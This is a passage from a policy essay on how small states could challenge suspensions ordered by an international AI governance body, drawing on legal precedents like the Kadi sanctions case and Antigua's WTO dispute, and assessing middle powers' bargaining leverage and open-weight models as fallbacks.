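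To challenge a decision effectively, a smaller state would need notice from the body in time to respond, with reasons specific enough to answer. It would also need standing, which is the right to bring a case, and a judge who is independent of the body. The judge would have to be able to order a remedy that repairs the harm, and powerful states would have to comply with the order.

### A blacklist and an outside court

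In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. Nobody showed him the evidence, and no UN court could hear his case. The committee removed names only by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could keep him on the list.

Kadi sued in the European Union, which had passed its own regulation to carry out the freeze. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review the measure, but the EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008. The European Court of Justice's *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008) explains that the judges reviewed only the EU regulation, not the UN resolution. They accepted that the EU could freeze money without warning, since a warned suspect might move it. But they ruled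 that the EU should have disclosed its grounds as soon as possible afterwards, which it never did. They annulled the freeze on Kadi but let it continue for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010, and won the appeal in 2013. Meanwhile, in December 2009, the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, talks to the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the matter to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, and dozens of others have come off the list through the same process.

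The European judges' rulings and pressure from several governments both contributed to this reform. Council members knew that the list would be much less effective if European courts kept annulling the freezes. But the Ombudsperson still covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and the office was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018.

An AI body would also depend on governments to carry out its decisions. If it told members to stop supplying chip-making equipment to the small state, the EU might pass a regulation binding Dutch exporters, and the state could challenge that regulation in the EU's courts. The European Court of Justice held in 2021 that Venezuela had standing to contest EU sanctions, though it later lost on the merits. A ban carried out only by the United States would be harder to contest, because American judges usually defer to the president on national security.

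### Winning against a stronger state

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that American laws kept its online casinos out of the US market. The US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the American government's record of the case, lists the rulings. In April 2005, the appeal judges found that the United States had promised to open this market. They accepted that its laws protected public morals, but said the United States had not shown that it applied them even-handedly, since American companies could apparently take remote bets on horse races. In March 2007, another WTO panel found that the United States had still not complied.

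Antigua had a public law to challenge, a right to sue and independent judges, but the remedy was a problem. The WTO normally lets the winner impose trade sanctions. According to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, Antigua argued that its sanctions would barely affect the United States and would badly damage Antigua's own economy. It asked instead to suspend American intellectual property rights, so that it could sell American films and software without paying their owners.

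Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion, while the United States put them at $500,000 (InformationWeek's *Antigua wins another round in online gambling fight with U.S*). The arbitrators settled on $21 million a year. In 2013 Antigua rejected American accusations of piracy and prepared to suspend protection of US intellectual property rights (IP-Watch's *Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection*, 2013). It never carried out the suspension.

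In 2007 the United States began negotiating to withdraw its promise on gambling altogether. By 2018 Antigua's ambassador was putting the country's total loss at $315 million, more than a quarter of its annual output. The United States replied that Antigua had made "extreme demands" and turned down repeated offers. The ambassador said that none of the offers reached even one per cent of the damage. In January 2025 an Antiguan official told local radio that a settlement might take almost another generation, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). The official added that the United States was still Antigua's most important trading partner and that Antigua would keep tending the relationship. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026.

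*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers the WTO's binding dispute settlement as a model for AI. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU statements as delivered at the regular DSB meeting* (2026). Its Appellate Body had run out of judges because appointments need consensus and the United States blocked them. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)).

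A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling unresolved. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February over a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. Some members have set up an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves, but the United States does not take part. If Antigua brought its case today, it might not even get a final ruling.

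The United States complains that the appeal judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and US officials say they have identified 56 examples. A small state could have the same complaint if an AI tribunal read new duties into a treaty. However, members could correct a bad interpretation by, for example, a three-quarters vote, so they don't need to let one government leave the court without judges.

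Nicaragua also won its case and had trouble enforcing the judgment. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the United States had broken international law by arming Nicaraguan rebels and mining the country's harbours. It ordered the United States, which had refused to take part in the main hearings, to stop and to pay compensation. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins such a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but in October 1986 the United States vetoed a call for compliance that eleven members supported. A new Nicaraguan government with better relations with Washington dropped the compensation claim in 1991. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council to enforce its tribunal's rulings would leave small states exposed to the same kind of veto.

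### Getting a hearing

The United States tested 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states in the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so only the cases against them went ahead.

The court dismissed all three cases in October 2016 without considering disarmament. The majority held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because it had not made its accusation clear enough to each country beforehand. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the case against Britain, the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president, who was French, cast the deciding vote to dismiss it.

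Six of the eight judges in that majority came from nuclear-armed countries, and the other two from Japan and Italy, which are American allies. This does not prove bias, since the judges from Australia and Slovakia, also American allies, dissented. But a small state might reasonably find such a court hard to trust. An AI treaty could at least remove the technical obstacle by stating that a written objection is enough to establish a dispute.

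Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people, led a campaign that brought climate change before the International Court of Justice without suing anyone. The UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and no state has a veto. Law students in the Pacific proposed the request in 2019, and Vanuatu's government took up the idea. It gathered a core group of countries, and 132 states eventually co-sponsored the request, which passed without a vote in March 2023. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, and that a state that breaches them may owe reparations.

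The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, which Vanuatu campaigned for, isn't binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases that produce binding rulings. A small state could seek an opinion on whether countries that host frontier developers must warn others of dangerous incidents. Vanuatu's campaign took about six years, so this method suits questions about general rules much better than urgent cases, such as a hospital that has just lost access to its AI model.

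The World Bank's Inspection Panel takes complaints from people rather than governments. The bank set it up in 1993 after protests over the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Two or more people can complain that a project harms them because the bank broke its own policies, and they can ask the panel to keep their names confidential. The panel's three members investigate, and they are barred from ever working for the bank afterwards. But the bank's executive directors, whose votes depend largely on their countries' shares, decide what to do about the findings.

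Nepalese villagers brought the first complaint in 1994, against the planned Arun III dam, and the bank withdrew from the project the next year. Nepal's government had wanted the dam, so the villagers' success was a loss for other Nepalis. In 2000, China withdrew its request for money to resettle farmers in an area that Tibetans regarded as theirs, after a critical panel report and a dispute among the bank's directors. The panel had no power to order either withdrawal.

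An AI body with a similar panel could take complaints from hospitals and patients when their foreign ministry was too nervous to complain. It could also take complaints from people whose government oppressed them, which would partly address Gädeke's concern that outsiders ignore a people because its government is bad.

| Mechanism | Notice and reasons | Standing | Independent judge | Remedy | Compliance by the strong |
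|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts (Kadi) | None until he sued | Yes | Yes | Annulment, in the EU only | Slow |
| UN Ombudsperson | A summary, after listing | People on one list | Mostly | Removal from the list | Good so far |
| WTO (Antigua) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no appeal judges now | Too weak to change US policy | No |
| World court (Nicaragua) | Not for secret operations | Yes | Yes | Order to stop and pay | No |
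| World court (Marshall Islands) | Not at issue | Only against three states, then dismissed | Yes, but hard for some to trust | None | Not reached |
| Advisory opinion (Vanuatu) | Not at issue | Through the General Assembly | Yes | Legal advice | Voluntary |
| World Bank panel | Partial | Affected people | Yes, but directors decide | Whatever the directors choose | Mixed |

The Ombudsperson's recommendations take effect unless powerful states act to stop them. Antigua and Nicaragua won their cases but still depended on action by the powerful state that had lost. This is another reason to make an AI body's penalties end automatically.

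### A complaint from notice to remedy

A treaty would first have to give the small state a legal right to its access. Without one, a state may generally end trade as it sees fit, as the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case. The treaty could then set up a standing group of perhaps fifteen judges, with one always on duty.

Suppose the board's monitors see accounts belonging to the small state's tax ministry probing the control systems of a neighbour's power grid. The board then suspends the whole country's access to the model, except for a restricted version that lets hospitals read scans but cannot write or run code.

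By noon on Tuesday the board must send the government and the hospitals a written notice that identifies the rule, the accounts and the times of the suspicious activity, and explains what would end the suspension. On Wednesday the government replies that someone must have stolen the passwords. The court's registry must accept this objection, and no founder can keep it off the list of cases.

On Thursday the duty judge holds a hearing by video. The judge has to decide only whether the board had reasonable grounds to act and whether a narrower order would have been enough, not who attacked the grid. The state offers to let inspectors read its access logs. The judge accepts the offer and limits the suspension to the tax ministry, so the hospitals and the cyber-security team get their full service back that evening.

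Three other judges hear the full case on the fourteenth day, after the court's own engineers have examined the logs. They must confirm or end the order by the twenty-first day, or it lapses. The judges find that criminals in a third country had stolen the passwords. They rule that the board was right to suspend the tax ministry at first, but wrong to suspend everyone else. The model's supplier restores the ministry's access without a new licence from the board. Either side may appeal on a point of law within thirty days, but the service stays on in the meantime.

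If forty hospitals each spent an extra $20,000 a day while they had only the restricted model, three days would have cost them $2.4 million. The judges could award them that amount from a fund the founders had paid into in advance. Antigua's experience suggests that a fund is much safer than relying on the losing side to pay.

Such short deadlines have some precedent. When a coastal state detains a foreign ship, the flag state can in some cases ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order the ship's prompt release. In November 1997 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, another very small Caribbean country, brought the tribunal's first case, over a tanker that Guinea had seized. Three weeks later the judges ordered Guinea to release the ship on a $400,000 bond, although Guinea took almost another three months to comply. Letting inspectors read the small state's logs would serve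 the same purpose as that bond, giving the board some security while the state got its service back.

The rules would have to differ for halts and inspections.

| Order | When it takes effect | First review | When it ends | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | At once, except for essential services | Within 3 days | After 21 days unless judges confirm it | Automatic restoration and compensation |
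| Halt to a training run | At once, after the developer saves its progress | Within 3 days | After 21 days unless judges confirm it | The run resumes, with compensation if the halt was unreasonable |
| Inspection | Within hours | Within 12 hours, to stop an abusive request | When the inspectors leave | Judges bar the use of improperly obtained material |

A country that objects to an inspection needs a hearing before it starts, because a trade secret cannot be made secret again once an inspector has seen it. But a long hearing would give a violator time to hide evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has twelve hours to stop a surprise inspection, and only a three-quarters majority can do so. An AI treaty could let a judge on call stop an obviously abusive inspection request within the same twelve hours. No government would have a veto, so a great power could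 not block inspections of its own laboratories.

### Secret evidence

If the board learned about the attack from an American spy or from a flaw in a model that others could exploit, it would have good reason not to publish either. But nobody can answer an accusation without details, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave none about the security concern behind it.

Some British security cases use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who can see secret evidence but generally may not discuss it with the person they represent. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the person must also know enough about the accusation to give the advocate useful instructions. A small state accused by the board could usually do this with a list of the accounts and times involved, which the board could provide without revealing how it got the information.

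Governments may refuse to show their intelligence even to judges. In the final Kadi ruling, the European Court of Justice held that judges must then decide on the evidence they have. An AI tribunal could adopt the same rule. Otherwise, any founder with an intelligence service could have a small state cut off merely by accusing it. The rule would sometimes restore access to a guilty state, which is a serious drawback, but the board could reduce this risk by collecting its own evidence.

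### Few experts

Rost points out that people can contest power only if they can tell when an interference is arbitrary. He is writing about citizens under a superintelligent governor, but a foreign ministry with no AI engineers has a milder form of the same problem. If the board reports that a medical model could help someone design a pathogen, the ministry may be unable to tell whether this is true.

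Subsidised lawyers would help, but they could not test the model. The tribunal therefore needs its own engineers, who could repeat the board's tests and explain the results to both sides. The board should also have to prove its case, since it made the accusation and holds most of the evidence. Small states could bring joint complaints to share the work, and the tribunal could publish its decisions so that ministries could use them in later cases.

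The tribunal's engineers would mostly come from the few companies and countries that build frontier models, because few people elsewhere have the skills. The tribunal could bar them from cases involving recent employers and train people from other countries, but for its first few years it would probably rely on experts whom some small states did not fully trust.

### Whether appeals would delay urgent action

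If a reckless developer could continue a dangerous training run until it lost its final appeal, it might finish the model first. A country helping attackers could keep its access for weeks while its lawyers argued. Supporters of a fast-moving council would say that a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe cannot allow such delays.

This objection is convincing against appeals that suspend an order, but orders in this procedure take effect at once. The Kadi judges accepted that money could be frozen before review. Scher and colleagues also allow action before review in their draft, where parties may move chips in an emergency and the technical body verifies the transfer afterwards. A violator would gain nothing by filing a complaint, and the board would lose only the ability to keep a mistaken order in force.

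The board can act first at little cost when the harm is mostly financial. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later. If a health ministry rented 1,000 chips at $2.50 per chip per hour, a two-week halt would waste $840,000, which a compensation fund could easily cover. For a frontier developer with 100,000 chips, the same halt would waste $84 million. A board that had to pay that much might hesitate too long, so it would be sensible to compensate large developers only when the board had acted unreasonably.

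Money from the fund cannot repair some mistakes, such as a patient's death after a hospital missed a tumour, so essential services should keep a restricted model from the beginning. Irreversible orders, such as those to destroy chips or delete a model's weights, should wait until the judges have confirmed them. The board could still switch the equipment off in the meantime.

Emergency powers also tend to become normal and expand, a danger Rost takes from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben. The board could let one order lapse on the twenty-first day and issue another on the twenty-second. This is a realistic worry, since the EU listed Kadi again within three months of losing in court. The treaty could require new facts for a second order and let the duty judge cancel any order that lacked them.

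### Keeping the judges independent

The WTO's appeal judges were independent until the United States blocked their replacements. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive and allowing a majority vote to choose successors if consensus fails. The founders could also fund the court several years in advance. Since Britain's case was decided by one vote, the treaty could require that most of the judges in any case come from states that do not build frontier models. The United States and China would probably object, but they might accept if the court could review only penalties, not the training limits themselves.

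That concession would carry a risk for the small state, because judges can apply only the rules they have. If the founders changed the treaty so that the board could suspend any country for "uncooperative conduct", even an independent court might have to uphold the suspension. The small state would then need a vote on the rule, or a clause in the founding treaty that stopped the founders from cutting off its hospitals' access.

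The procedure would also protect the small state much better as a defendant than as an accuser. If the board suspended the state unfairly, the order could lapse without anyone's cooperation. If an American company's agents broke into the state's hospitals, the judges could find the United States responsible, but they could not make it pay more than the founders had already put in the fund. They also could not stop the company's next training run if the US government refused to help.

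## What bargaining power smaller states have

A government that cannot win a vote or enforce a judgment may still get better terms if the founders need something it has, or if it can manage without them. The hypothetical state of three million people has very little the founders need. Outside the United States and China, perhaps a dozen middle powers hold most of the leverage over AI.

### Who can withhold what

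| What a state could withhold | Who has most of it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and materials | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Chips already in use keep working |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on American military support |
| Cobalt | Congo | Stockpiles and substitutes |
| A large market | The EU, India, Japan | The buyers lose the product too |
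| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France, India | People can move |
| Sites and electricity for data centres | The Gulf states, the Nordic countries | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Votes in universal bodies | Every state | Resolutions rarely bind great powers |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats this as a source of bargaining power for the Netherlands. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a dominant supplier's power also depends on stockpiles, the cost of switching and the time needed to build new capacity. A rival to ASML would take many years to build. Still, a Dutch embargo might take a year or more to hurt American AI companies, while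 Washington could cut off a Dutch hospital's AI model the same day. Washington could also restrict some of ASML's sales, because American export rules cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology.

Congo produces about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops. In 2025 it suspended exports and then set quotas, which raised prices and forced battery makers to revise their plans, according to allAfrica's *Le pays a transformé le marché du cobalt* (2026). Congo's exports in the first half of 2026 were 59% below their 2024 peak. But Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) found that buyers were regaining bargaining power by September, because demand was weak and exporters had rushed to use their quotas in June. Congo suspended exports again on 30 November after a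 long fall in prices, which its regulator blamed on lower consumption and growing stocks (AP, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries*, 2026). Congo can therefore move the price of cobalt, at least for a while, but this gives it little say over AI, because carmakers need cobalt much more than AI developers do and many batteries now contain none.

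Large buyers have another kind of leverage. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6% of the EU's output, on goods, services and building works, according to Brookings. A small state with an economy of $30 billion that bought at the same rate would spend about $4 billion on everything from roads to medicines. An AI company could easily do without the part of that spent on its products.

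Governments find it harder to withhold talent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which leaves more for other countries to employ. But American companies can buy foreign ones. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

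A country with cheap electricity could ask for guaranteed access to models in return for hosting a company's data centre. It would have little leverage before construction, when the company could still choose another site. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a host's position often improves once a foreign company has sunk its money into a mine or a factory. This should be less true of a data centre, because the owner can ship the chips out or disable them remotely.

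In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that "technological swing states" can influence the superpowers if they have both technical capacity and the flexibility to work with either side. A small state may have the flexibility but lacks the capacity. It does have a UN vote, which both superpowers have sought for their AI resolutions, but that vote would be worth much more as part of a bloc.

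### Align, pool or threaten

Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands has. They can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme. They can share computing and research with other countries, or hedge, as Japan does, by combining American systems with domestic ones. Hedging requires a lot of expertise, and an aligned country has few alternatives if its patron's priorities change. Sharing might be best for small states, because ten of them could buy computing together and employ engineers that none could afford alone.

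Forethought argues in a newsletter essay on middle powers that the United States needs its allies to beat China. It says these allies should offer their help in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses. With access secured, they might stay prosperous without building frontier AI, because much of the value it creates may go to the owners of factories, brands and specialist knowledge, most of which are outside the United States.

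This threat works only while the superpowers are rivals, so joint control by Washington and Beijing would take away the allies' main bargaining tool. Forethought also advises middle powers to use more AI so that AI companies would lose more by cutting them off, though the middle powers would lose more too.

Brookings advises against using chip supplies to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which these countries would pool large training runs, computing and testing while each kept control of its own applications. Governments would commit part of their procurement to one another's suppliers. Members would get access in return for their contributions, and a supermajority would approve major allocations.

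Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus was a company with capital and binding orders, and it became a global competitor. The cloud project Gaia-X was a standards association with little capital, and it never produced a rival to the American providers. Washington might resist even a modest coalition. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters described in August 2026, said governments could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

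### A coalition against superintelligence

Under a more ambitious proposal, middle powers would try to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Members would accept limits and inspections similar to those in the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.

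The agreement would define red lines for dangerous research and set a penalty for crossing each one. A country that continued the research would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once so that none faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence before any attack, but that claim would be very hard to reconcile with the UN Charter.

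The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and Japan together would meet the output requirement at market exchange rates, but they have only about 7% of the world's population. To meet the population requirement, they would need India or several countries the size of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria. This would give large, poorer countries real influence over the terms, although India wants to build its own models and might well refuse to join.

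The coalition's combined economy could initially be smaller than that of the United States. Its designers expect staying out to become less attractive with each new member, until one superpower joins and the other is isolated. They accept that even isolation might not deter a government that believed superintelligence was within reach.

The United States could also offer individual members good terms for leaving the coalition. The designers have suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. These might hold the coalition together, but they would also trap small members in it, and could give larger members the kind of power over them that the coalition was meant to deny the superpowers.

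### Whether dependence is already too deep

Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can do much. He argues in The Straits Times that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make smaller nations' problems worse. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Even Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings proposes as the start of a coalition, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export rules. It aims to finish its robotics model around 2030. In a paper on AI crises, Chatham House (2026) says global coordination is close to impossible at present. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's attempt to lead on global guardrails needs the support of the United States and China.

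This is a convincing case against trying to build a rival frontier model or force the superpowers to stop, but bargaining for access requires less leverage. South Korea only needs to ensure that cutting off its access would do the United States more harm than good, which is easier than winning a trade war. Its memory chips may be enough for that today, but perhaps not once AI has helped American companies replace them.

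The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to a state of three million people without chips, scarce minerals or a large market. Belfield acknowledges that further research is needed on poorer countries' bargaining power and the deals they might get with it.

### A second privileged tier

A successful middle-power coalition could leave these countries further behind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how models are used through its market, regulations or regional position. The small state would not qualify. Under the Brookings rule of access in return for contributions, it could expect little access because it would have little to contribute. The coalition against superintelligence would also restrict the state's AI imports and exports if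 the state stayed out.

Middle powers could reply that their success would help everyone. If they built a reliable third source of AI, small states would have another supplier. Middle powers also share small states' interest in published rules and independent judges. But they might settle for privileges of their own, as the chip-making founders would in the plan for an "Intelsat for AGI".

A most-favoured-nation clause could stop middle powers from making separate deals. It would resemble the one in China's nineteenth-century treaties, but it would benefit weaker states. If South Korea obtained sixty days' notice before any cut-off, every other member would get the same. South Korea might object that the founders would concede less if they had to offer every member the same terms. The treaty could therefore limit the clause to notice, appeals and essential services, where the founders would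 give up little by extending the same terms to everyone.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

A country with nothing to withhold can still reduce its dependence by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best public closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

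Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months. *How far behind are open models* finds a wider gap, of eight to ten months, on tests whose questions are not public. Even a ten-month gap would hardly matter for writing discharge letters, but it could matter for cyber security, where attackers might be using a newer model.

Running an open-weight model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Even if engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or eighteen Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A whole health service would need many copies. A state that relies on open-weight models also depends on someone continuing to publish new ones, and Beijing could tell Chinese companies to stop. Publicly developed models are a partial alternative. Mozilla's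 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

### Why effective control weakens the alternative

Suppose a closed model that can help an amateur design a pathogen appears in December, and the founders of an AI body restrict it to vetted laboratories. If open models stay three months behind, anyone could download an equivalent by March. Users can often remove a published model's safeguards by retraining it, and nobody can recall the copies. To keep such an ability scarce for years, the body must therefore stop developers from publishing models that have it. The same rule would prevent the small state from replacing its older fallback with a better one.

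A ban on new open-weight models could greatly weaken a smaller state's bargaining position. In the earlier example of a club that cut outsiders' benefits from 10 units to 4, the founders could get a state to sign by offering anything above 4. If a good open-weight model raised the value of staying out to 8, they would have to offer more than 8. The ban would gradually lower that minimum again.

How quickly a small state's fallback fell behind would depend on the regime. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the gap would not grow, because nobody could lawfully train a much better model. Under the Intelsat plan, the project's own models would keep improving, while outsiders would need permission to train above a fixed limit. A fallback that started three months behind might be several years behind by the time the state wanted to leave.

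The draft's halt would restrict some research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous system with fewer chips (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). A country with few chips would have the most to gain from such research, and its universities could lose the chance to make up for scarce hardware with better methods.

A careful treaty could reduce this conflict by judging models by their dangerous abilities instead of their general quality. Developers might then publish a model that reads medical scans well but knows little virology. Separating safe from dangerous abilities would be much harder in cyber security, where defenders and attackers need the same skill. The founders would have a good reason to restrict the small state's alternatives there, so it would be even more important that they offer something in return.

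### What could make up for it

Chatham House recommends written agreements that guarantee access to AI and specify when a supplier may suspend it. A middle power might negotiate one alone, but a small state would need the treaty to guarantee access to every member. The guarantee could cover the models that hospitals, schools and tax offices use, and an independent court could enforce it. A promise of equal access to "current, safe" AI would protect small states less, because the treaty's founders could decide later what counted as safe.

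Shared ownership would give the small state money without much control. In principle, its share of the Intelsat project might cover the cost of domestic infrastructure for open-weight models, but profits might take years to arrive, and the state could be cut off before then. The founders could instead pay part of the share upfront, as computers that the state would own and install on its own territory.

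Local computers would help only if they held a useful model. The treaty could require developers to leave approved copies of essential models on inspected machines in each member country and to replace them every six months. During a dispute, the hospitals would lose the updates but keep the model. The founders would reasonably worry about theft, since a stolen frontier model could do great harm. They could instead supply smaller models trained for medicine or administration, which would be less valuable to a thief.

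A state that withdrew from the treaty could keep these machines and models as long as it still allowed inspections of them. It would lose new frontier models, its vote and its share of later profits, but its government would not have to choose between objecting to a new rule and keeping its hospitals running. The founders might fear that states would join, collect their computers and leave. Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar problem, and some of their agreements require inspections of what they supplied to continue after the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

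The cyber-security team is the hardest case, because no sensible treaty would let a departing state keep a tool that can break into its neighbours' power grids. An international service could run the tool and send every country, member or not, patches for its own software. The state would then depend on the service to look for security flaws and report all of them. It could check the patches it received, but it would struggle to discover a flaw that the service had found and not disclosed.
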